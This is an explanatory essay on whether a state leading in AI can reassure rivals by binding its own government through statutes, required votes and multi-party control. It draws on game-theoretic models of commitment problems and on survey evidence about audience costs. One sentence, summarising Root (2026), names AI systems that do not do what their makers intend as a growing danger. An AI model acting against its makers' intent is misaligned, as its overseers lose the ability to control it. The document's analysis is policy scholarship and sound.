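# Domestic law and divided control as a leading AI state's promise of restraint to its rivals

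## Why a state that leads in AI might limit itself by law

In international politics, reassurance is the attempt to persuade another state that one will not attack or coerce it. Advanced artificial intelligence may make reassurance both more necessary and harder. If one state gains much stronger AI than any other, the states that fear it may act before its advantage is complete. The leading state would be safer if they believed that it would not use the advantage to destroy or subjugate them. One proposal is that the leader should pass domestic laws that bind its own government, so that its rivals have more than its word to rely on. Most writers on the subject have the United States in mind as the leader and China as the rival.

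### What a rival might fear

The fear starts from forecasts about AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as the most capable people, and superintelligence means AI far beyond that. AI systems already help to build their successors, so a small lead could grow into a very large one. Some writers think this could end in a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough power for one state to impose its will on all others and keep that position. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects some of the boldest versions of the claim. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks that a lead of only months could be decisive, and that the military advantage would hold "even against nuclear deterrents". Dan Hendrycks and co-authors write of a "strategic monopoly" that would let one state reshape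 world affairs on its own terms.

Nuclear weapons matter most here because they now protect weaker powers from stronger ones. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reviews how analysts think AI could cancel that protection. It might find and destroy an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make possible an impenetrable missile defence. American officials have done little to ease rivals' fears. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, and President Donald Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which a Chinese planner could reasonably take literally.

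A rival that expects to be at the leading state's mercy later might consider a *preventive attack*, an attack made now to avoid that outcome. Karl Mueller describes what such an attack could look like in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. The targets might be laboratories, chip plants, data centres, power lines or the researchers themselves, and the means might include missiles, cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider states that go to war to secure the advantage for themselves as well as states that fight to deny it to others.

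### Why a bare promise does not help

War harms both sides, so both would be better off if the leader promised restraint and the rival did not attack. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why bargains of this kind can fail even between rational governments that understand each other perfectly. The rising state would gladly promise today not to exploit its future strength, but once it has that strength, it will have a reason to exploit it, and no world government exists to enforce the promise. The declining state can foresee this, so it may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a bargain that both sides would prefer fails because one side will later have reason to break it.

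Fearon's illustration is the First World War. German leaders watched Russian military power grow and feared what Russia would do with it in the Balkans, where its ambitions threatened Germany's ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise moderation in order to avoid an attack. But a stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans, Austria would have had to put up with it, and everyone knew this in advance. Such a deal, Fearon writes, was "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing." (Fearon does not think that this logic produced the war by itself, only that it made Berlin much more willing to risk one.)

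The mistrust comes from the situation and can arise even if nobody is wicked or mistaken, so a leader cannot remove it just by being sincere. On Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once the other side has grown stronger, even if it does not expect an invasion. A law against attacking the rival would not address that fear, because the leader could still get its way in every negotiation without using force.

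Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that several routes to war share one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power. To keep the peace, the temporarily weak side must offer its adversary at least as much as the adversary could get by fighting now. But what it can concede today is limited, and it cannot credibly promise to keep making concessions once it is strong. If the shift is large and fast enough, no credible offer can match what the adversary could get by fighting. The bolder forecasts about AI describe such a shift.

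Powell lists "the inability of one Congress to bind another" alongside international anarchy among the reasons why parties cannot bind themselves. A leading state therefore cannot easily make up for the lack of a court above states by passing a domestic law, because a later legislature can repeal it.

Fearon mentions that a rising state could ease the problem by transferring away or limiting the sources of its new strength. European powers did something like this when they allowed one another compensating territorial gains. A domestic legal limit is a milder version of this idea. Because it leaves the strength in place and restricts only what the government may do with it, a leading state might accept the limit, but a rival might doubt it.

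### The case for demonstrating restraint

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) is the fullest treatment so far of how a leader could make such a promise believable. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could show its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, even if it had AI that would let it do so easily. They call such threats "trampling". The options they consider include diplomacy, choosing officials with a record of moderation, writing rules into AI systems, and changing the law on war. They also sketch far more speculative schemes, such as housing American AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction that could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word.

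Patell and Guest think the feasibility of credible restraint depends on how frightened the rival is. If the rival feels sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and will want to use it, credible restraint is difficult, though a great deal of policy effort combined with technical breakthroughs might achieve it. If the rival has realistic doubts on these points, restraint becomes much more feasible. Patell and Guest don't expect any single near-term measure to suffice in either case, and they want to layer several. They say restraint deserves a place beside the alternatives, without claiming that it is the best strategy. One alternative is to preserve a balance of AI capabilities between states. Another is to make the American AI industry resilient and prepare counters to an adversary's AI-enabled forces, as Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend in *The AGI Rideout Strategy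 for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*.

Two obstacles recur throughout Patell and Guest's analysis. The first is that a penalty that looks heavy today may look trivial to a state that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. The second is that intentions change, because governments change and because power changes the people who hold it. Law can help somewhat with the second obstacle, since a statute remains in force after the president who signed it leaves office, but it helps less with the first.

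Patell and Guest argue that limits on the American government matter even though American companies are building the strongest AI, because the government can buy what the companies make and may draw closer to them in future. Foreign observers also may not distinguish between the companies and the government. When DeepMind's program AlphaGo mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

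### Three devices, and three ways to reassure

A *statutory ban* is a law that forbids the government to use AI for a named purpose, such as a first strike meant to leave another state unable to retaliate. It applies regardless of what the president wants, until the legislature repeals it. *Required legislative authorization* allows the use only after the legislature votes for it in the particular case. *Multi-party control* means that an AI system can be used for a given purpose only if several independent parties agree. Those parties might be government departments, courts, the company that runs the system, or even outsiders. The law might require their agreement, or the system might be built to need it, like a lock with several keys.

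Any of these could reassure a rival by imposing a penalty only if the government breaks its promise, which scholars call *tying hands*. Officials who defy a ban risk prosecution. A president may lose support among voters or in the legislature (an *audience cost*), and the country may lose trust abroad (a *reputation cost*). How often governments actually suffer these penalties is a separate empirical question. Patell and Guest doubt that such penalties could make the promise credible on their own. The penalty would have to outweigh what even an aggressive government would expect to gain from dominating its rivals, and a state that had achieved dominance might not care much what anyone else thought of it.

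A limit could also work by requiring the consent of a *veto holder*, a person or body that may refuse. This could reassure a rival even if the president would think an attack worthwhile, as long as the rival believes that at least one veto holder would refuse and that the president could not go around them. It only partly avoids the problem of the prize's size, because a prize large enough to tempt a president may also tempt a legislature. Veto holders add little reassurance if they share the president's party, information and ambitions.

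A legal limit can also give rivals warning, because repealing a law takes time and usually happens in public, as does a debate over whether to authorize force. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage includes such warning in the definition of a harmless AI programme. If the owner's plans were to change, outsiders would see signs of it early enough to act. A rival that expects some months' notice has less reason to attack now on a suspicion. But the notice is of no use to a rival that has already lost its means of defence, and if the rival can still strike, the opening of a repeal debate might provoke the attack.

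The devices rely on these effects to different degrees. A ban relies mostly on the consequences of breaking it, and gives some warning if the government repeals it openly before acting. A required vote gives someone a veto and usually leads to a public argument, although legislatures can also act in a day or meet behind closed doors. Multi-party control depends on a party refusing to go along, and gives warning only if that party is free to tell the outside world. All three are open to *override*, meaning any lawful, legally doubtful or secret way for a government to act despite a limit.

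### Whether the danger is real

Legal self-restraint would be wasted effort if AI could not deliver a decisive advantage, and there are serious reasons to think that it cannot. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argued that AGI will probably not undo nuclear deterrence. To do so, it would have to make possible either a first strike that disarms a nuclear power or a nearly perfect defence against its weapons. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, road-mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles more or less at once. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation that no one can rehearse, so even a superintelligent adviser could not reliably estimate its chances. The defender can also add decoys and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile defence would not be enough, because a state could still smuggle bombs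 in, much as traffickers smuggle drugs.

Fearon also does not think AI-driven wealth would change this. North Korea has a tiny economy and thousands fewer warheads than the United States, yet the United States cannot safely invade it or coerce it into giving up its weapons.

This argument is strong, but it covers only states with well-protected nuclear forces. Most states have none, and Fearon accepts that AGI could make conventional weapons more effective against them. Fearon also accepts that AGI might weaken a state's current nuclear deterrent, and that the rush to restore it could itself be dangerous.

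Michael Mazarr, a colleague of Mueller's at the research organisation RAND, disputes a different part of the premise. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", unevenly across fields, with years of testing and manufacturing between a clever idea and a usable advantage. No single moment would then offer one state the chance of absolute hegemony. If this is right, it matters a good deal for the commitment problem, because Powell's mechanism depends on a shift that is fast as well as large. But this is a forecast, and many small steps in a single year could still amount to a sudden shift if a rival could not respond as quickly.

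Mueller argues that stability depends less on what AGI can do than on what decision-makers expect of it. Rendall and colleagues add that even unjustified worries about a first strike might make states quick to attack in a crisis. Mazarr grants that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, but reports that Chinese experts do not currently see a profound strategic disadvantage approaching. Mueller also notes that China might be content to follow closely behind and copy, or might doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private laboratory. The danger of a preventive attack therefore looks low at present, though it could rise.

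Reassurance is worth offering even while a rival's fears are weak, because those are the fears that modest measures can reduce enough to matter. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use one to trample others. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a rival would attack if it put the chance of subjugation above 5%. If it is certain of the first two points and 90% sure of the third, a law that halves the last figure leaves its overall fear at 45%, and it would still attack. If it puts the three chances at 30%, 50% and 40%, its overall fear is 6%, and the same law lowers this to 3%, below the threshold. The rival may also expect to catch up eventually, in which case the limit has to hold only until then.

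### Whether restraint concedes too much

Patell and Guest argue that restraint is meant to benefit the United States, in reply to the objection that a country in the lead should not make concessions to its adversaries, even by calming their fears. They argue that a preventive war with a peer or near-peer would be extremely damaging even if the United States stood a good chance of winning. Their strategy requires only that Americans not think the ability to trample other countries is worth the risk of such a war. As a precedent, they cite the Cold War, when the United States at times shaped its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the capacity to win a nuclear war against the Soviet Union.

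The reply works well against the charge that restraint is a gift, but less well against two narrower worries. First, a state that binds itself gives up flexibility, as Brundage observes, and a loosely worded limit on attack could hinder defence or the protection of an ally. Second, as Patell and Guest themselves point out, a state known to be able to bind itself becomes a target for pressure to bind itself further. Rivals can reasonably ask it to respect other countries' sovereignty, but they may then ask for more. Both worries are reasons to keep the limits narrow and draft them precisely.

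## How strong a limit must be to keep a rival from attacking

Patell and Guest's paper includes a small game-theoretic model adapted from earlier games by Fearon and Powell. The model contains no data, but it separates two things a legal limit might do, which are to prove that the leading state is peaceful and to restrain that state even if it is not. In the model, a limit can almost never prove that the state is peaceful.

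### The game

The leading state is on its way to a decisive strategic advantage and is either restrained or aggressive. A restrained leader would gain nothing from exploiting the advantage against its rival, while an aggressive leader would gain an amount V_D. The leader knows its own type, but the rival knows only roughly how likely each type is.

The leader moves first by making a promise, backed by a penalty m if it later breaks it. The rival sees this and decides whether to attack or wait. If it attacks, each side loses c and the game ends. If it waits, the leader obtains its advantage and decides whether to exploit it. If the leader does, the rival loses V_B, and the leader loses m but gains V_D if it is aggressive. If the leader keeps its promise, there is peace and both sides score zero. The rival likes peace best, but because V_B is larger than c, it would rather fight than be exploited.

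Such a game is solved by working backward from the last move. An aggressive leader that already has its advantage keeps the promise only if its gain from dominance, V_D, is no larger than the penalty for breaking the promise, m. If it would gain 60 from dominance, a penalty of 40 still leaves it 20 ahead, so the penalty must be at least 60 to deter it. The rival can calculate this in advance, so it can safely wait if the penalty is large enough, but it attacks if the leader promises nothing. Both types of leader want to avoid the attack, so both make the promise.

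The rival therefore learns nothing about the leader's intentions from the promise. It waits only because a large enough penalty makes those intentions irrelevant. The promise would be informative only if an aggressive leader refused to make it, and such a leader has no reason to refuse. Refusing brings a war, with a loss of c. If the leader promises, it loses nothing until it breaks its word, and it can put off that decision until it has its advantage. So a rival should not take a president's signature on a ban as evidence that the president is peaceful.

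Patell and Guest find one special case in which the two types behave differently. Suppose an aggressive leader also fears leaving its advantage unused, because the rival might then build powerful AI of its own and erase the lead. Call this extra loss r, and suppose that a restrained leader does not feel it. The two types then behave differently if r ≥ c and V_D ≤ m − c, because an aggressive leader would rather fight now than either leave its advantage unused or exploit it later and incur the penalty. If war costs 10 and dominance is worth 60, r must be at least 10 and the penalty at least 70. The restrained leader then makes the promise and gets peace, while the aggressive leader refuses and war follows.

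The promise is informative only because some leaders prefer war to making it. This aversion to the promise also makes an aggressive leader harder to bind. If such a leader has inherited the promise from a predecessor, as governments inherit laws, the penalty for breaking it must exceed V_D + r to hold the leader back.

The finding that promises reveal nothing depends on the aggressor being patient and believing that the rival will attack. A real leader might think the rival was bluffing and refuse even a mild limit, and the rival would learn something from that refusal. But a leading state can't count on its rival to infer good intentions from a law.

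### Four ways to make a promise costly

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes tying hands, which creates a penalty for breaking a promise, from sinking costs, which means giving up something now that no later action can recover. Mobilizing troops is the usual example of sinking costs, although it ties hands too. *International Institutions* (Martin 2010) credits Fearon with clarifying the difference between commitment and signalling, which scholars had often confused. Tying hands changes what a government will later want to do, while sinking costs is supposed to show what it already wants.

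Quek (2021), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two kinds of costly signal differ both in when the government pays and in whether the payment depends on what it does later, which leaves two more combinations. The government pays *installment costs* in the future whatever it does, like the upkeep of a nuclear base on an ally's soil. It pays *reducible costs* up front but can recover them by doing as it said. Quek's example is a state that builds bomb shelters to back up a threat of war, since the shelters repay some of their price if war comes. Patell and Guest adapt this idea to promises of restraint. The leading state would hand over a deposit and get it back by not exploiting its advantage.

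The table gives an aggressive leader's payoffs in Patell and Guest's model once it has its advantage, leaving aside the special case.

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays m | Payoff if it keeps the promise | Payoff if it exploits its advantage | Size of m that holds it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks the promise | 0 | V_D − m | V_D or more |
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | −m | V_D − m | No amount |
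| Installment | Later, whatever it does | −m | V_D − m | No amount |
| Reducible | Now, but it recovers m by keeping the promise | 0 | V_D − m | V_D or more |

With sunk and installment costs, the leader loses m whether or not it exploits its advantage, so exploiting it always leaves the leader better off by V_D. These costs also don't reveal an aggressive leader, because it has more to gain than a restrained one from being left alone until its advantage is complete. If dominance brings a gain of 60 and a war costs 10, an aggressive leader would bear a sunk cost of up to 70 to avoid being attacked. A restrained leader would give up long before that, because it would avoid only the loss of 10.

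Much of the effort of passing a law is a sunk cost. A president might spend a year and considerable political favour on getting a ban through Congress, but in this model that effort would not reassure rivals, since an aggressive president would make it too. An annual budget for inspectors would be an installment cost. Quek describes a further weakness of this kind of cost, which is that the payer may stop paying, so the promise to keep paying may need its own tied-hands commitment. Patell and Guest allow that sunk costs could help in one indirect way. Voters might resent a broken promise more if the country had already spent heavily on it, which would raise the penalty for breaking it.

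In theory, reducible costs work just as well as tying hands, but in practice they differ in who has to act after a violation. With tied hands, prosecutors, voters or foreign governments usually have to punish a government that has just become overwhelmingly powerful. With a deposit, someone else already holds the money, and the violator has to get it back. Patell and Guest see problems with deposits too. If the holder must return the deposit on a fixed date, an aggressive leader can wait for that date and attack the day after. If the holder keeps it indefinitely, a dominant state might take it back by force.

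Penalties that take effect unless somebody stops them fall in between. Patell and Guest point to the "snapback" clause in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Any party could report a serious breach to the UN Security Council, and sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A domestic law could work the same way, for instance by making a programme's funding lapse automatically after a forbidden use. But a real government might trigger the penalty while defending an ally, or because an adversary had faked the evidence of a violation. That is a reason to keep penalties smaller than the model would allow, since in the model a restrained leader never incurs the penalty m and could safely make it enormous.

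Quek also ran experiments on all four kinds of cost, with 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each participant read about an imaginary country that threatened war over some territory. The threat carried a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and participants rated how likely the country was to carry it out, from 0 to 6. With reducible costs, the average rating rose with the cost, from 3.11 to 4.04 to 4.95. With the other three kinds, a low cost was no more convincing than none. For tying hands, the ratings were 4.45, 4.18 and 4.91, and the initial drop was not statistically significant. Ordinary Americans judging an imaginary threat are a poor guide to how a rival's officials would judge a real promise of restraint. Still, the results offer little support for trying to reassure rivals with a token penalty.

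### When intentions change

Patell and Guest also allow for changing intentions by letting a restrained leader turn aggressive, with probability p, between making its promise and gaining its advantage. The rival then loses p × V_B on average if it waits and c for certain if it attacks, so it holds off only if p ≤ c/V_B. If it would lose 10 from war and 100 from being exploited, it will tolerate at most a 10% chance that the leader turns. Patell and Guest add that a rival may assume the worst by default, because no official has ever held this kind of power and there is no record of how people behave with it.

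In this formula, p stands for two events together, a leader that wants to exploit its advantage and a penalty that does not stop it. In the earlier result, a penalty of at least V_D held back even an aggressive leader, so a turn to aggression should not have mattered. Here Patell and Guest assume that the penalty fails to hold back a leader who has changed. That could well happen, because a new president might want dominance more than the law's drafters imagined, or the penalty might by then look trivial. The formula also assumes that the rival starts out sure the present leader is restrained, but a promise that both types of leader make gives the rival no grounds for being sure.

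### An example with layered limits

Separating those two events shows how strong domestic limits must be. This extension is not in Patell and Guest's paper, and its numbers are invented. Let a be the chance that the leader comes to want to exploit its lead, and f the chance that the limits fail against a leader trying to get round them. The probability of exploitation is then a × f, and the rival does not attack if a × f ≤ c/V_B.

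With c still at 10 and V_B at 100, the rival will tolerate a risk of 10%. Suppose it sees a 25% chance that the leader is already aggressive, and a 20% chance that a restrained leader would turn aggressive. Then a is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.20, or 0.40. Without limits the risk is 40%, so the rival attacks. To bring the risk down to 10%, f must be at most 0.25.

Now suppose that the leading state has banned a first strike and requires a vote of the legislature before any use of force, and that each limit would fail half the time against a determined government. Either limit alone leaves a risk of 20%, which is too high. If the two fail independently, both fail a quarter of the time, and the risk is exactly 10%, which is just low enough to keep the rival from attacking.

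They stop sufficing if a single act can remove both. Suppose there is a 20% chance that one override, such as an emergency declaration, sweeps away the ban and the vote together. Then f is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25, or 0.40. The risk rises to 16%, and the rival attacks. (How often governments have actually escaped their own laws in this way is a matter for the historical record.)

Adding more limits of the same quality lowers f slowly. A third brings it down to 0.30, and a fourth to 0.25, which is just enough. Closing off the shared override would lower f as much as those two extra limits. If the chance of the shared override were 25% or higher, adding more limits exposed to it would never be enough, because f can't fall below the chance that all the limits are removed at once. One party's control of the presidency, the legislature and the courts could have the same effect as a formal legal power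 to override the limits.

These conclusions are sensitive to c/V_B, which nobody can measure. If the rival expected to lose 30 from war instead of 10, perhaps because it feared nuclear retaliation, f could be as high as 0.75, and either limit would be enough on its own. If it expected to lose 500 from exploitation, because it foresaw destruction rather than subordination, f could be no higher than 0.05, which would take five independent limits that each failed half the time. The same laws might therefore reassure one rival and leave another ready to attack.

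### What the model leaves out

In Patell and Guest's model, the leader either exploits its advantage fully or not at all. Real states can also exploit an advantage partially, and a ban on the worst acts may leave lesser ones open. Suppose that a law made a devastating attack impossible, so that f was zero for that act, but still let an aggressive leader impose a loss of 40 on the rival by extracting concessions. With a at 0.40, the rival would expect to lose 16 by waiting and only 10 by fighting, so it would attack despite the perfect ban. To prevent this, the law would also have to limit the loss from concessions to 25 or less.

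The leader's advantage is also permanent in the model. A temporary one would do the rival less damage, and Rendall and colleagues report an argument that espionage could make any lead short-lived. But an aggressive leader that expects to lose its advantage has a reason to use it quickly, and the same fear makes it harder to bind in the special case. A shorter lead therefore lowers V_B but may raise the penalty needed to back the leader's promise.

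The model also assumes that the advantage arrives in a single jump and that the rival gets one chance to attack before it does. *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2015) analyzes shifts over many periods instead, and finds that slow but persistent ones can also cause preventive war, sometimes only after a delay. Reassurance would therefore still be necessary if AI progressed gradually. The rival could reconsider attacking many times, and limits that satisfied it one year might not satisfy it the next.

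The rival in the model is certain that dominance is possible and coming. If it thought the chance was only 50%, f could be as high as 0.5, and the two limits with the shared override, at 0.40, would be enough after all.

Doubt can also lead to an attack. *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War* examines states that decide whether to invest in a large increase in military power. If rivals can see that decision perfectly, the state does not invest, because it knows they would attack. If it might invest in secret, they may strike without clear evidence that it has. The more effective such attacks are, the more likely states are to launch them against a country that is not arming at all. A law on how a government may use its AI does not reassure a rival that fears what the government might be building in secret.

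Finally, an attack in the model always removes the danger, at a cost of c to the rival. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks or strikes on data centres could eliminate another state's AI programme. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, though either might risk war rather than accept the other's dominance, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how much the odds of success matter in a nuclear standoff. A first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is the chance of success, D the damage from failure and I a fixed cost. With I at 10 and D at 100, the prize must exceed about 22 if success is 90% likely, 120 if it is 50% likely, and 1,000 if it is 10%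 likely.

If an attack has only a chance s of removing the danger, the rival holds off as long as a × f ≤ c/(s × V_B). In the layered example, when s is one half, the rival tolerates a risk of 20% instead of 10%, and the two limits with the shared override are again enough. A leading state that hardens its data centres can therefore rely on weaker legal limits, at least after the hardening is complete. Until then, a rival may attack sooner because it sees its chance of success falling.

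The rival can also use means short of war, such as sabotage. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as two competitors who can each sabotage the other. In the simplest version, both choose sabotage, although cooperation would bring the highest economic growth. Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the contest less stable. Cooperation can emerge under some conditions, but only when Root also includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse or AI systems that do not do what their makers intend. A leader's promise not to exploit its advantage would not by itself end such a contest, because each side would still have a reason to slow the other down.

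## Whether voters and foreign governments punish broken promises of restraint

In Patell and Guest's model, a promise restrains an aggressive leader only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from dominance. Political scientists have studied two such penalties closely, the anger of voters at home and the loss of trust abroad. Their evidence comes from past crises and surveys about hypothetical ones, and most of it concerns threats of war. Reassurance instead requires a public that punishes its government for fighting after it promised not to.

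### A theory built for threats

Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) treats an international crisis as a war of attrition, in which each government can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A government that backs down incurs an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation escalates, so a government that keeps escalating probably means to fight. Fearon expected democracies to do well in such contests because their leaders answer to voters.

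Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, distinguish two effects in the argument about audience costs. Risking an audience cost shows the adversary a leader's determination. It can also "lock in" a leader who did not at first care enough about the dispute to fight over it, because retreat has become worse than war. A promise of restraint can rely only on lock-in, since peaceful and aggressive leaders would both make the promise.

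A promise of restraint would also be harder to lock in than a threat. A leader usually has to carry out or abandon a threat while the public is still watching the crisis, but a promise not to exploit an AI advantage might have to last ten years with no crisis to remind anyone of it, and a later president may be the one who breaks it.

Moon and Souva (2016), in *Audience Costs, Information, and Credible Commitment Problems*, argue that audience costs help when two states might fight because each is unsure of the other's resolve. When the main trouble is a commitment problem, theory gives no reason to expect audience costs to matter. This weakens the case for relying on them to make a promise of restraint credible, because the fear of a rising AI power is a commitment problem. But a penalty large enough to change what the leader later wanted to do would help with a commitment problem too.

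### Breaking a promise to stay out of a war

Michael Tomz ran the founding experiment on audience costs in 2007. Americans read about a country that had invaded its neighbour, and they rated how the US president handled it. A president who threatened to intervene and then did nothing scored 16 points lower than one who stayed out from the start. Of the respondents who explained their disapproval, 72% objected that the president had said one thing and done another.

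If people dislike inconsistency that much, they should also punish a president who promises peace and then goes to war. Levy, McKoy and colleagues tested this in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015). They recruited 2,226 Americans online in the summer of 2014 and gave each one of six versions of Tomz's story. In every version, the invader keeps going after the president's first statement. The table shows how many approved of the president's handling of the crisis.

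| What the president said | What the president did | Reason for changing course | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US would stay out | Stayed out | – | 51% |
| The US would stay out | Sent troops | None given | 41% |
| The US would stay out | Sent troops | New information | 51% |
| The US would send troops | Sent troops | – | 53% |
| The US would send troops | Stayed out | None given | 29% |
| The US would send troops | Stayed out | New information | 65% |

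To isolate the effect of the broken promise, Levy and colleagues compared the two presidents who sent troops without any change in the information. One had promised to stay out, and the other had threatened to go in. The difference was 12 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 19. The equivalent comparison put the penalty for an empty threat at 22 points.

The 12 points may overstate the effect of the promise. Some of the 53% who approved of the consistent president may have been rewarding the president for carrying out a threat, and nobody read about a president who said nothing and then sent troops. The president was also helping to drive out an invader, which is very different from using AI to subjugate a rival. Voters might punish unprovoked aggression much more severely. They might also care less about a promise if the country that relied on it was an enemy.

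A president deciding whether to break a promise of restraint must compare breaking it with keeping it, which is not the comparison in the experiment's main result. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, made a similar point about threats. A threat is credible only if backing down would hurt a leader politically more than fighting would, so it is not enough to know that backing down is less popular than never getting involved. In the experiment by Levy and colleagues, approval was 51% for a president who kept the promise and 41% for one who broke it. It was also 51% for a president who broke the promise and cited new information.

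Later experiments disagree about whether the penalty exists. Quek (2017) used a similar design and also found that the public punishes a leader who violates a commitment to peace. But when Takei and Paolino repeated the experiment by Levy and colleagues in July and August 2021, respondents supported a president who broke a promise to stay out just as much as one who had been consistent (*Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?*, 2022). They did find a penalty for empty threats, as many other studies have. Takei and Paolino suggest that scholars have overstated the importance of consistency, or that voters care about it only in some periods and circumstances. Either would make the penalty less useful to a leading state that wants its rivals to rely on it years from now.

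In these experiments, the leader who breaks the promise is the same one who made it. A new president could call the promise a predecessor's mistake, and voters who had just elected that president might well agree. A president in a final term also has less to fear from voters.

### What voters object to

Levy and colleagues also found that the broken promise raised by more than 30 points the share of respondents who thought other countries would be unlikely to believe future American promises. Respondents saw about as much damage in an empty threat. But the broken promise raised the share who called the president incompetent by only 8 points, compared with more than 30 for an empty threat, and it hardly changed opinions about harm to the country's reputation. Americans apparently recognised that foreigners would trust their government less, and many didn't hold that against the president.

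Some of voters' apparent anger at inconsistency may be dislike of belligerence. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, point out that voters may object to a president who bluffs both for threatening war and for going back on the threat. Experiments that don't separate these objections may overestimate how much people care about inconsistency. The balance also varies a good deal with the leader's supporters. Hawks tend to worry that inconsistency will damage the country's reputation, while doves worry at least as much about belligerence.

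If the leading state attacked after promising restraint, voters would have grounds to object to both the attack and the broken promise. Doves would punish the attack even without a promise, so the promise adds little to their opposition. Hawks care more about consistency, but they are also the voters most likely to welcome the attack. A war-weary American public may reassure a rival somewhat, but it would do so even without the promise.

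Leaders can also reduce the penalty by explaining themselves, as Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz showed for threats in 2012. In their experiment, 39% approved of a president who backed down after citing new information, compared with 33% for one who never got involved, although the difference was not statistically significant. Levy and colleagues used the same explanation, which combined new intelligence with the agreement of military experts. In a follow-up survey, they found that each part reduced the penalty by itself.

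Voters may accept even a thin excuse for a broken promise. Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019), in *Is There a Trump Effect?*, ran an experiment during the 2016 presidential transition and found that both Donald Trump and Barack Obama could reduce the political damage from an empty threat by saying that backing down was "in America's interest". Even Democrats who doubted Trump's credibility accepted this from him. Any government about to exploit an AI advantage could say the same, and could add that secret intelligence, which voters cannot check, had revealed a danger.

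Evers and colleagues found that Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally for empty threats. This is mildly encouraging, since it means a president could not count on party loyalty to cancel the penalty. But they were studying threats, for which the penalty is well established, so their finding does not show that the president's own party would object to a broken promise of restraint.

A bigger problem is that the punishment may depend on whether the president succeeds. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* reports that the largest part of the penalty in such experiments comes from voters thinking the leader incompetent for not achieving the outcome they wanted. It also finds that earlier estimates are biased, because the stories changed what respondents expected to happen next as well as whether the president had been consistent. If voters mainly punish failure, a leader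 who attacks and quickly wins would escape most of the punishment, and a state with a decisive strategic advantage would, by definition, expect to win.

In *Satisfaction, Alternatives, Investments and the Microfoundations of Audience Costs*, Hoffman, Agnew and colleagues argue that people punish leaders for breaking foreign-policy promises only if they feel committed to the relationship the promise concerns, using the United Nations and NATO as cases. Americans are unlikely to feel that way about a country they regard as their main rival, the country that most needs reassuring. Voters might therefore be more likely to punish a leader for breaking a promise made jointly with allies or through an institution they value.

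People in authoritarian states can also disapprove of broken promises. *Public opinion, international reputation, and audience costs in an authoritarian regime* (2020) reports survey experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults, in which empty threats and commitments drew disapproval of the Chinese government. If China were the leading state, its government could not assume that the public would be indifferent to a broken commitment. But a Chinese leader cannot lose an election, so public disapproval would have to exert pressure through the party elite or through fear of unrest.

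### The historical record

Audience costs are hard to find outside surveys. Snyder and Borghard searched crises since 1945 for leaders who were punished at home for failing to carry out a threat, or who acted as if they feared it. Their main cases were the Cuban missile crisis, the Suez crisis, the war between China and India, and the Iran hostage crisis. They found hardly any evidence of audience costs, and no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for not carrying out a threat. Where audience costs did appear, the public had already wanted a hard line. Marc Trachtenberg's 2012 study of about a dozen great-power crises found no evidence of audience costs.

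One of Snyder and Borghard's explanations is that leaders avoid clear commitments. They cite research by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing on twentieth-century crises, which found no instance of a threat that created a new commitment. Leaders preferred vague warnings of "grave consequences", which let them retreat later by claiming that the other side's action was not the type they had warned about, or that some minor sanction had already carried out the threat. Leaders can evade promises of restraint in similar ways. A president who has promised not to use AI for "aggression" can describe an attack as defence, or say that a cyber operation was not an attack at all.

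Another of their explanations weakens the case for reassurance more. They argue that publics care more about the substance of a policy than about whether the leader's words and deeds match. If so, a public that thought dominating China was a good idea would forgive the broken promise, and one that thought it was a terrible idea would object even without a promise.

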